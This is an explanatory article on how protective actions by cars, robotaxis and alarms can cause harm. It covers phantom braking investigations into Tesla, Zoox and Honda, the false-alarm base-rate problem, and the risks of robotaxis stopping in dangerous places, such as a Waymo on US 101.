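# Protective actions that cause harm: phantom braking, robotaxi stops and alarm fatigue

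## What protective actions are and four ways they cause harm

Cars, robotaxis and hospital monitors react to signs of danger by braking, stopping, pulling over or sounding an alarm. These reactions prevent a great deal of harm but occasionally cause some. In June 2022, a Tesla Model Y driving on highway 395 in California with its cruise control on braked sharply three times within 10 to 20 minutes, with no vehicle or obstacle ahead. In a complaint to the US road-safety regulator (VehicleFlaws, *NHTSA Complaint #11471539*), the driver wrote that a car following closely could well have hit the Tesla.

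A protective action is an action taken to reduce harm in response to detected or suspected danger. The definition includes suspected danger because a machine acts on an estimate, which can be wrong. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated vehicles, similarly describes "active safety systems" as systems that identify perceived dangers and then alert the driver or control the brakes, throttle or other parts of the car.

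An ordinary control error does not involve an estimate of danger. A faulty brake caliper that pulls the car to one side is a control error, and a new caliper fixes it. In phantom braking, a vehicle slows unrequested when nothing ahead calls for it. This is a protective action gone wrong if the software had registered an obstacle, such as a stopped lorry, because braking would have been right had the obstacle been there. The two problems can be hard to tell apart from the driver's seat, but they need different repairs. Making software slower to brake might make people less safe, which is not a risk with replacing a caliper.

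### Assistance, emergency braking and automated driving

Driver assistance handles part of the driving while a person supervises and does the rest. Adaptive cruise control, for instance, holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead. If it slows for no reason, the driver can press the accelerator.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when it predicts a collision, whether a person or an automated system is driving. SAE International excludes it from driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over the driving. People often confuse it with adaptive cruise control, since both can brake without the driver's input. NHTSA, the US regulator, closed its investigation of the Tesla complaints with its *ODI Resume* (2026), which treats the unexpected slowing as separate from AEB. In those cars, AEB comes with audible and visible collision warnings.

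An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, as in a robotaxi. No one on board is responsible for correcting it. A person elsewhere may provide remote assistance, which means they give the system advice or confirmation but don't steer the vehicle.

When a robotaxi cannot or should not continue its trip, its ADS is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The movements it makes to try to get there are called the minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE International's definition allows the vehicle to stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes first, or drive back to its depot, depending on what has failed and where. The entry *minimal risk condition* in Connected Automated Driving's European glossary gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move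 to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop at once. The risk is therefore minimal only relative to the options open to that vehicle at that moment, and the stopped vehicle and the people around it may still be in danger.

### False and missed activations

A false activation is a protective action taken when the danger it guards against is absent. A missed activation is a failure to take the action in time, or at all, when the danger is present.

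Many AEB systems use time to collision to decide when to brake. This is roughly the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, built a simple system of this kind that brakes moderately below 1.6 seconds and fully below 0.6. If an engineer raised the first threshold to 3 seconds, the car would brake earlier for the stationary lorry, but it would also brake for the driver ahead who was slowing to turn off and would have been gone in two seconds. Lowering the threshold would reduce this unnecessary braking but make the car brake later for the lorry.

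A simulation from November 2026 shows the exchange clearly. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added emergency braking to a learned driving program. To choose the settings, they replayed camera images from 41 simulated drives that had ended in a frontal collision and 62 that had passed without incident, and counted how often each setting would have triggered braking.

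| Setting | Collisions with braking at least 1 second before impact (of 41) | Incident-free drives with braking (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 36 | 38 |
| Somewhat tighter | 34 | 24 |
| Chosen for use | 29 | 19 |
| Strictest | 24 | 15 |

The trade-off between preventing collisions and avoiding needless braking changes down the table. The first step prevents two fewer collisions and spares 14 harmless drives from needless braking, while the last prevents five fewer and spares only four. Early in the tuning, most of the needless braking came from cars parked along the kerb, whose outlines in the camera image stuck out sideways into the planned path. Trimming the outlines and watching a narrower corridor removed much of it, but the narrower corridor also contributed to collisions. In the first full simulation with braking switched on, 12 collisions remained that were the car's own fault,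 and six of them involved obstacles about two metres to the side that entered the corridor too late or not at all.

Switching the braking on still greatly improved results by the simulator's scoring. Across 150 scenes, the number with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11 on average. The number in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car rose from 15 to 25 in the first set of runs. Some of that rise may come from cars that avoided an earlier crash and so were still on the road to be hit, but Hiratsuka and colleagues warn that abrupt braking is a hazard in traffic. The simulator did not count a rear-end hit as the braking car's fault, so its scoring favored braking freely.

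A better detector can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, so the trade-off between them holds only for a given detector. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained an automatic emergency braking (AEB) model at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and compared it in simulation with the company's rule-based system. The trained model scored 67.8 on a 100-point scale for avoiding or softening collisions, while the rule-based system scored 47.5. On a scale for not braking needlessly, the trained model scored 97.7 and the rule-based system 96.2. Engineers still have to set a trigger point for the better detector.

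All these counts assume that someone can judge whether an activation was needed, which is difficult. Betschinske and Peters find three competing standards in the literature: whether the driver would have expected the intervention, whether the situation was objectively risky, and whether a collision would have happened without it. When a driver ahead turns off just in time, the risk is high and many drivers would welcome the braking, but no collision would have happened without it. The activation is therefore justified by the first two standards and false by the third. Human reviewers can also approve braking triggered by a "ghost object", something the sensors reported that was not there, because the scene looked dangerous for some other reason. Under the definition above, that activation is false because the danger that triggered it did not exist.

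### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose real dangers occur in 1 of every 1,000,000 encounters on the road. A system catches 99% of them and fires falsely in only 1 of every 10,000 harmless encounters. Over 100 million encounters there are 100 real dangers, of which the system catches 99. There are also almost 100 million harmless encounters, and these produce about 10,000 false activations. So the share of activations that answer a real danger is

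$$\frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 10^{-4} \times (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. The detector gives the right answer in 99.99% of encounters, and about 99 of every 100 activations are still false.

Catching the missed 1% of dangers would hardly change that figure, because false activations far outnumber justified ones. Cutting the false-activation rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000,000 harmless encounters, would raise the justified share to about half. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) similarly argues that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive driver warning with a low false-alarm rate will mostly be wrong.

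Systems on the road can do far better than the example. For the first 10 million km, Li Auto's model had no control of the brakes and only logged when it would have fired. The company's reviewers checked every logged event by hand and found more than 100 justified activations for each false one. To match that ratio with the example's numbers, a system could activate falsely in no more than about 1 of every 100 million harmless encounters. The result is impressive, but it depends on which of the three standards the reviewers used, and it leaves out dangers the model missed.

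The ratio also depends on where the system runs. The simple AEB that Betschinske and Peters built never fired in almost 36,000 km of recorded highway traffic, but it produced 169 braking events for them to classify in 602 km of recorded driving at intersections. Where danger is common, there can be far fewer false alarms for each real danger. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor for driving programs whose planned paths ran into a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. The monitor caught between 34% and 54% of the episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. Catching more episodes still meant more false alarms, but false alarms and real dangers came at similar rates.

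Whether a 1% share is tolerable depends on how much harm a false activation does compared with a missed one. A needless chime does very little harm, but a needless hard stop at motorway speed can cause a crash.

### Four ways to do harm

False activations are only one route to harm. A protective action can also answer a perfectly real danger and make matters worse.

1. The danger is absent. The Tesla on highway 395 is an example. The international safety standard ISO 21448 treats unintended emergency braking as a hazardous behaviour in its own right, because a following vehicle may hit the car or people inside a vehicle may fall. In an example from the standard that Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through, AEB must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

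2. The danger or fault is real, but the response is hazardous in that place. During severe weather in Austin, Texas, in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution and stopped where they partly blocked traffic, one of the places being a ramp. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, list this among a dozen incidents in which automated vehicles stopped badly or mishandled the people around them.

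3. The response rests on a wrong account of what has happened. In San Francisco in 2023 a robotaxi run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, misread the collision, and dragged the person while pulling over.

4. Repeated signals wear out the people who must answer them. A nurse who has answered dozens of monitor alarms that needed no action may come late to the one that does. Engineers call a related pattern the cry-wolf effect, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites earlier work in which a person and an alarm together outperformed the person alone only when false alarms were fairly rare.

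Unlike the other three, the fourth kind of harm does not require any single activation to do damage. It builds up over hundreds of alarms until someone fails to respond to a real danger. For the same reason, warning earlier does not necessarily make a system safer. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* explains that an earlier collision warning gives the driver more time but is also more likely to be unnecessary, which erodes trust in the next one.

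The boundaries between the other three are less clear, as an example of remote assistance in SAE International's document shows. A robotaxi detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The stop belongs in the first group because there was no danger, but it also seems to fit the third, because the software had a wrong account of the scene and treated the bag as something solid.

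One way to classify a case is to ask what the vehicle should have done with correct information. With the bag, it should have kept driving, so the stop was a false activation. After the San Francisco collision, the robotaxi clearly needed to respond, but its response suited a different event, so that case belongs in the third group.

Where the bag lies does not affect this sorting, though it may greatly affect the harm. A robotaxi that stops for a bag just beyond a blind crest is in more danger than one that does so on an empty side street, but better recognition of bags would have prevented both stops. If the object in the lane is a fallen ladder, the vehicle is right to stop, and better recognition no longer helps. It then matters whether the vehicle can stop somewhere the next driver over the crest will not hit it.

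## Phantom braking: slowing for a danger that is not there

Before a vehicle brakes for an obstacle, its software has to detect an object, track it, predict whether the two will collide, and decide whether the collision is close enough to act on. Adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking (AEB) and robotaxis all use some version of these steps. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US rule requiring AEB, describes several sensors and sub-systems that together detect an imminent crash. An error at any step can make the car brake when there is no danger. Early errors are especially hard to correct because later steps often receive a list of objects without the raw sensor signal.

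### How the error arises

Radar measures distance and closing speed well, but many car radars measure height poorly. A bridge whose underside is 4.5 metres above the radar in a car's bumper is only 2.6 degrees above straight ahead from 100 metres away, and a dip in the road can bring it level. Closing speed doesn't distinguish the bridge from an obstacle, because a car doing 70 mph approaches a girder and a stopped lorry at the same speed. In a bulletin quoted by the Indianapolis television station WTHR, Nissan warned that certain railway crossings and metal overpasses could trigger needless braking. The steel plates that cover roadworks cause similar trouble, and official tests for false activation use one as a decoy. Engineers can program the software to ignore stationary objects, but it will then ignore stopped lorries too.

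A camera records shape and colour in detail, but the software has to infer distance. The shadow of a bridge on bright tarmac has a hard dark edge, much like the base of a solid object. Small errors in the image can also distort estimates of time to collision. One way to make these estimates is to measure how fast an object's image grows. At 70 mph, the image of a stationary object 100 metres ahead grows by about 1% between frames if the camera takes 30 a second. If the software draws the outline 1% too large in one frame, the object seems to grow twice as fast, and the estimate drops from 3.2 seconds to about 1.6. The simple AEB system that Betschinske and Peters built would start braking at roughly that point.

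Tracking should catch such slips, because the software compares many frames and can discount an object that appears in only one. But the software can also keep tracking an object after it has gone, or place it in the wrong lane. At 80 metres, a one-degree error in direction shifts an object's apparent position 1.4 metres sideways, which can make a car in the next lane seem to be partly in the vehicle's path. In *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter about false braking, NHTSA asked Honda how its system handles "false target tracks", how far a sensor can be misaligned before the car reports a fault, and whether radars on other cars interfere with the system.

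If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software needs a rule for whether to brake. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1 of every 1,000 harmless encounters, and that their errors are unrelated. A car that brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle brakes falsely in 1 of every 1,000,000 harmless encounters, but it misses almost 10% of real obstacles. A car that brakes when either sensor reports one misses only 0.25% of real obstacles, but it brakes falsely in about 2 of every 1,000 harmless encounters. Real sensors won't do this well, because their errors are partly related. For instance, a bridge can produce a misleading radar return and a misleading shadow at nearly the same spot.

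Prediction can fail even when the car has detected and tracked everything correctly. The simplest forecast assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. If a cyclist is 3 metres from the car's path and rolling towards the kerb at 3 metres per second, this forecast puts them in the path in one second, though most cyclists would stop. Preventing this error requires a better model of how cyclists behave rather than a sharper camera.

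The last step is the trigger, which can act too early. Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) covers 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles whose camera software, Hyundai says, was "conservatively tuned" to detect frontal crashes. The cars braked earlier than their drivers expected, and Hyundai's remedy brings the timing closer to what drivers expect. Matching drivers' expectations is the first of the three standards for judging an activation, and perhaps the easiest to satisfy by braking later. But braking later carries its own risk. Uber's test cars held back some braking to avoid false alarms before one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018.

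### The Tesla investigation

Complaints about unexpected braking in Teslas began to climb in November 2021. NHTSA had received 99 by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened investigation PE22002 into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

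The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers braking while the driver was using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot (which also steers) or Full Self-Driving (which needs a supervising driver). It doesn't cover automatic emergency braking (AEB), which stays active when these features are off.

By the end, NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own, a total of 25,900 without duplicates. NHTSA lists 3,547 distinct vehicles, so if that count covers all the reports, they involved about 0.5% of the cars, with roughly seven reports per car. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within 1 to 3 seconds, which ranges from moderate braking to nearly the hardest possible on a dry road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The cars did not stop or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

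Many drivers reported phantom braking on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. Tesla had switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the change. A car without radar has no second measurement of distance to check against a misread shadow, so the change is a plausible cause. But this is only a correlation. Sunshine and shadows are common on highways, and NHTSA did not publish how often the same cars drove through such conditions without braking. Restoring the radar might not have solved the problem either, because radar can mistake bridges for obstacles.

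Tesla released two software updates to address the problem, in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before it closed its investigation. The updates probably helped, but the number of complaints also depends on how many people think to complain. NHTSA noted that complaints had coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. Some of the decline may therefore come from fading publicity, or from owners getting used to the braking.

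NHTSA closed the case without requiring anything of Tesla, citing the low demonstrated hazard as a reason. It said that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it reserved the right to act later.

### The Zoox collisions

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a tiny fleet by comparison, but its cars' braking contributed to several injuries. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two of its test vehicles within five days. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), both vehicles were Toyota Highlanders driving themselves in daylight, and both riders had minor injuries.

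Zoox described the San Francisco crash of 28 April in the chronology it sent to the regulator. A motorcyclist riding between lanes went around other traffic and came up fast behind the car, crossing from the left side of its lane to the right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked harder than necessary. The motorcycle then hit the car.

Braking in such a situation makes room if the rider is about to cut across the front of the car, but takes room away if the rider is still behind. Suppose a motorcycle is 10 metres back and closing at 5 metres per second. If neither vehicle changes speed, the rider has 2 seconds before contact, which is often enough to steer around the car. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, contact comes after 1.2 seconds, at a closing speed of 12 metres per second. The car's response to a predicted collision has made one more likely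 and far more violent. This was a false activation when judged by what the car should have done with correct information, because holding its speed would have been better. However, the approaching motorcycle was real, and detecting it better would not have helped.

The Las Vegas crash four days earlier came from a different error. Zoox wrote that its car braked too hard for a cyclist alongside just as a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Shepardson and Sophia, reporting on the company's filing, wrote that this fault occurred when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk and the traffic light had just turned green. People behind expect the car in front to move off at that moment.

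NHTSA then reviewed the company's records of hard braking and found that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). All four involved a vulnerable road user, the regulator's term for people such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injury. One had not met the threshold for mandatory reporting. Possible cases of phantom braking also appear in crash reports on Waymo's robotaxis.

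Zoox at first held that neither fault was a defect, since the situations were unlikely and the harm slight. But it filed a recall on 13 March 2025, citing NHTSA's position and transparency, and accepted in the filing that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". The recall covered 258 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025). Zoox had already repaired the software in its test cars in July 2024 and in its driverless fleet by 7 November. The company reported no recurrence of either fault after 28 April 2024, and NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March 2025.

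### How much room the driver behind needs

The difference between the Tesla and Zoox outcomes has a lot to do with simple mechanics. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, and the driver behind copies whatever the front car does after a reaction time *t*. The rear car is then always where the front car was *t* seconds ago, less a fixed distance. So the gap between them is the distance that the front car covered in the last *t* seconds, plus a constant. When the front car slows by Δ*v* and settles at the new speed, that distance shrinks, and the gap shrinks with it:

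$$\text{gap lost} = \Delta v \times t$$

How hard the front car brakes doesn't affect the result of the formula, as long as the follower brakes equally hard. At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres in a second, so a driver one second behind has a gap of 31 metres. The calculations below assume a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

| Speed lost by the front car | Gap lost | Gap left | Shortest headway that avoids a collision |
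|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 3 m | 28 m | 0.1 s |
| 10 mph | 7 m | 25 m | 0.2 s |
| 20 mph | 13 m | 18 m | 0.4 s |
| 40 mph | 27 m | 4 m | 0.9 s |
| 70 mph (full stop) | 47 m | None, 16 m short | 1.5 s |

The last column is the reaction time multiplied by the fraction of its speed that the front car loses. A driver whose headway is shorter than their reaction time may therefore avoid hitting a car that only slows down, but cannot avoid one that brakes to a stop. If the front car brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared, the follower in the table hits it after about 3.4 seconds at a closing speed of about 27 mph, while both cars are still moving.

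The Tesla reports fall in the second and third rows. Even the larger drop leaves more than half the gap to the vehicle behind, which agrees with NHTSA's judgement that the cars did not lose enough distance to cause a collision. Drivers who pressed the accelerator would have lost less.

The margin depends on the follower, however. A distracted driver who takes 3 seconds to react loses 27 metres in a 20 mph slowdown and just avoids the crash. At half a second's headway, an alert driver has about 2 metres left. Many drivers also brake more gently than the car in front, at least at first. If the front car brakes at *a* and the follower at a lower rate *b*, the loss grows to

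$$\Delta v \times t + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{a}\right).$$

If a car loses 20 mph in 2 seconds and the car behind it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the total is 24 or 25 metres instead of 13. That still fits within 31 metres, but a second weakness, such as a slower reaction, would use up the rest. Tesla-type phantom braking is therefore survivable for most following drivers but dangerous for a few. Some of the harm may also have gone unreported, because the complaints came from people in the braking car, who might drive on without knowing that someone further back had crashed.

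The table does not cover the Zoox riders, because its calculation starts with both vehicles at the same speed. If a car slows by only 10 mph, at 6 metres per second squared, a follower who starts at the same speed and brakes the same way after reacting loses 7 metres of the gap. A motorcyclist already closing at 5 metres per second, with the same reaction time and braking, loses 20 metres. In city traffic at 25 mph, a one-second gap is only 11 metres. A motorcyclist also has no bodywork for protection, so even a slow collision can injure.

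The comparison between the two companies is somewhat unfair to Zoox, because NHTSA could search Zoox's hard-braking records for collisions that nobody had complained about. But the mechanics suggest that a count of phantom braking events is a poor measure of danger unless it also accounts for how much speed the car lost and the traffic behind it.

### When emergency braking fires falsely

AEB can slow a car much more than the Teslas slowed, and may stop it completely. If the gap calculation is roughly right, complaints about false AEB should include more crashes. NHTSA's investigation of the Honda Accord and CR-V, which began in 2022, offers a way to check this. TFLcar's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Honda Phantom Braking Issue Affecting 3 Million Cars* reports that the regulator widened it in 2024 to 2,997,604 vehicles. By then, NHTSA had 1,294 complaints of AEB braking without cause, of which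 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Adding Honda's own reports and removing duplicates raised the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents.

NHTSA has published the same counts for other vehicles. *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) covers the Nissan Rogue, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers the Volkswagen Atlas, and *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers the Honda Insight and Passport. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 heavy Daimler lorries.

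| Vehicles | System that braked | Complaints to NHTSA | Complaints alleging a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control, Autopilot, Full Self-Driving | 1,182 | 0 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | AEB | 1,294 | 31 |
| Nissan Rogue | AEB | 129 | 3 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 106 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | AEB | 44 | 0 |
| Daimler lorries | AEB | 32 | 3 |

Across the four groups of cars with AEB complaints, owners alleged a crash in 37 of 1,573 complaints, or 2.4%. At that rate, the Tesla complaints would have alleged about 28 crashes, but they alleged none. Publicity probably explains part of the difference, because it brought in Tesla owners with milder experiences. Even if only a tenth of the Tesla owners who complained would have done so without the publicity, the same rate would give about three alleged crashes. Owners who have crashed are more likely to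 complain than those who were only startled, so 2.4% is surely far above the share of all false activations that end in a crash. Still, the difference is in the direction that the gap calculation predicts.

The evidence on lorries fits less well. Daimler told the regulator that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and reduced speed by about 5 mph, which would shorten the gap by 3 metres. Yet among 347 reports from all sources, NHTSA found 24 involving a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. A small minority of long or hard activations could account for this, in which case the typical activation is a poor guide to the risk. NHTSA also found that the same lorries had a significantly lower rate of claims when fitted with a rival AEB system, Wabco OnGuard. Some false braking therefore seems avoidable with equipment already on sale, unless OnGuard's rate is lower because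 it misses more real dangers. The claims can't be used to check this, since they cover only needless braking.

Honda and Volkswagen both said that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Many owners told NHTSA that dealers either could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. Both accounts may be true, since a system can work as its engineers intended and still brake when the driver sees no reason for it. In a lawsuit against Honda over the braking, some owners said they had stopped driving their cars, although the Miami Herald (2026) noted that a button turns the system off. Turning it off stops the false activations but also removes the protection. The jury found for Honda, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*.

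Three months after reports of that verdict, Honda offered a software update. In *Product Update*, a 24 July message to dealers, Blank (2026) attributed possible "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to software programming issues. A week later the company revised its technical bulletin, and Honda's *Product Update* (2026) describes the new software as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the car slows. The software applies to cruise control and road-departure braking as well as AEB.

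Neither document calls the update a safety recall. In March 2026, Hyundai had also proposed less than a recall, a service campaign, for its cars that braked too early, after reports that included four rear-end crashes and four alleged injuries. Following feedback from NHTSA, it decided on a recall in May and planned to notify owners from 17 July. As far as is publicly known, the Honda investigation has led to neither a recall nor a closing notice, and it was probably still open in December 2026. The investigation covers Accords and CR-Vs up to the 2022 model year, but the Honda update covers Accords only up to 2020 and CR-Vs only up to 2019.

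## When a stopped vehicle is itself the danger

Phantom braking usually ends within seconds, because the car speeds up again or the driver presses the accelerator. A robotaxi whose software cannot continue the trip may stay stopped in the road until someone arrives to move it.

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo robotaxi onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Waymo had begun testing on freeways but had not qualified this car for them. Unable to continue, the car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next 2 minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles came off the ramp and drove around it. A fifth, a Honda SUV, tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup's driver lost control, and the truck veered right, broke through a steel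 railing and dropped over 15 feet to a road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* draws on Waymo's report to describe a crash in which neither vehicle touched the Waymo. The Waymo was on a road it was not qualified to use, so the stop was not a false activation, but it stopped in a very bad place. A driver leaving the ramp at 45 mph covers 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, about as long as many drivers take to react.

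In early March 2026, another Waymo stopped on a highway on-ramp in Miami. A passenger wrote on Reddit that roadworks had brought the car to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across the ramp. The passenger said that it stayed there for 45 minutes before it was towed, and that several cars had to swerve around it. Nobody crashed. Waymo told the Miami New Times that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence".

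### The manoeuvre, the condition and the risk that remains

SAE International's J3016 taxonomy defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. People often confuse this condition with the manoeuvre that leads to it and with the risk that remains afterwards.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that braking without any analysis of the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre". Such braking may end in a good place by chance, as any other movement may. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car losing its connection on an urban road and braking in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the vehicle behind reacted, and judged straight-line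 braking unsafe under their assumptions.

SAE International's definition of a "minimal risk condition" doesn't limit how much risk may remain after the vehicle stops. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish it from a "safe state", in which a system poses no unreasonable risk.

The car on US 101 stopped without hitting anything and stayed there, so it arguably met the definition. A truck went through a railing minutes later.

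The taxonomy allows a vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path, but it also gives stopping in lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", its term for what the vehicle does when the ADS can no longer act. It treats this as different from reaching a minimal risk condition. Two cars stopped in the same lane in the same way may therefore be classified differently, depending on which part of the vehicle applied the brakes.

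### Motorway lane, shoulder and slow street

The remaining risk depends heavily on the speed of other traffic. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver needs about 25 metres to stop at 25 mph and about 108 metres at 70 mph. If a bend or a lorry hides the stopped vehicle until it is 60 metres away, a driver at 25 mph stops well short of it, but a driver at 70 mph hits it at about 62 mph.

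Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compared stopping places for privately owned cars from the point of view of a remote operator who must decide what the vehicle does next. They based their ranking on reasoning about speed and traffic, not on measured risks.

| Where the vehicle has stopped | Risk of staying there | What the operator should try |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Usually unsafe | Rejoin traffic or limp to the shoulder, with very high priority |
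| Motorway hard shoulder | Usually the lowest on a motorway, but not always acceptable | Stay, rejoin traffic, or limp to the next exit |
| Lane of an urban or rural road | Lower than in a motorway lane | Move aside, unless the fault makes moving more dangerous |
| Side of an urban or rural road | Low enough to allow time | Wait for recovery, or rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

Moving a stopped vehicle can also be dangerous. The connection to the operator could drop halfway, leaving the vehicle in a worse position. A damaged vehicle could swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers who have got used to the stationary car may not expect it to set off. Even a working car may be safer staying on the hard shoulder, because rejoining the motorway means pulling out from a standstill into fast traffic.

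Rules make it harder for an automated vehicle to end a stop than to begin one. Under the EU regulation that Kröger and Brettin quote, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. This makes sense for a car with a brake fault, but it works badly in a case like US 101, where the car stopped because it was on the freeway and that cause could not go away while it stayed there.

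In two brainstorming sessions with up to eight people, Kröger and Brettin also explored what might happen after stops with five different causes. In some scenarios, the vehicle stopped on the shoulder and its position became unsafe as traffic changed. They note that an operator may have to choose between leaving a vehicle in an unacceptable position and making an unacceptable move. They suggest keeping automated vehicles off roads where they could only stop dangerously, even if they can drive there well. This is probably the best remedy for foreseeable cases, but it needs a backup, because Waymo was already keeping the US 101 car off freeways when a routing error put it on one.

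Remote help can create a similar gap. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and asks a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails partway through, the operator can no longer steer the car, and its own software was not designed to drive there. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system could still perform a proper minimal risk manoeuvre.

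### How often stopping goes wrong

A writer at Understanding AI looked for Waymo's mistakes in reports the company submitted to NHTSA between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026. The writer picked out 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
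| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another road user crashed into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

Half of the rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Another 13 involved a moving Waymo, six a Waymo giving way, four a Waymo picking up or dropping off a passenger, and one a queue of stopped cars. Understanding AI concluded that other drivers' mistakes caused most of the 78 crashes, and that when Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious.

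The US 101 stop is the clearest example. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was crossing against a red light. The cyclist rode into the side of the car, and might have missed it if it had kept moving. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes for a dog, and the vehicle behind hit the Waymo. In San Francisco, a Waymo was hit while stopped in a no-stopping zone. Another Waymo stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and a car hit it from behind. Another set off, stopped again and put on its hazard lights for no stated reason. In a separate case, a car stayed on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes.

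In one crash, by contrast, a moving Waymo may not have been cautious enough. It braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. That makes roughly seven possible errors of too much caution and one of too little. The numbers are too small for a reliable ratio, but it is fairly clear that too much caution was the more common problem.

This doesn't mean Waymo should make its cars less cautious. A company that tunes its software to avoid hitting people should expect most of the remaining mistakes to come from too much caution. If a less cautious setting removed all seven but added two collisions with pedestrians, the result could easily be worse. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars also have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

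The accounts come from Waymo, which has an interest in how they read. "Hit from behind" describes which vehicle struck which, but it is weak evidence of whether the front car braked for a good reason. The review also leaves out stops that caused no serious crash, such as the one in Miami, and any crash further back in traffic that Waymo didn't learn about. Even with complete facts, fault can be hard to assign. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Understanding AI that one could ask whether a Waymo had stopped in a lawful place, or whether a taxi would have stopped there.

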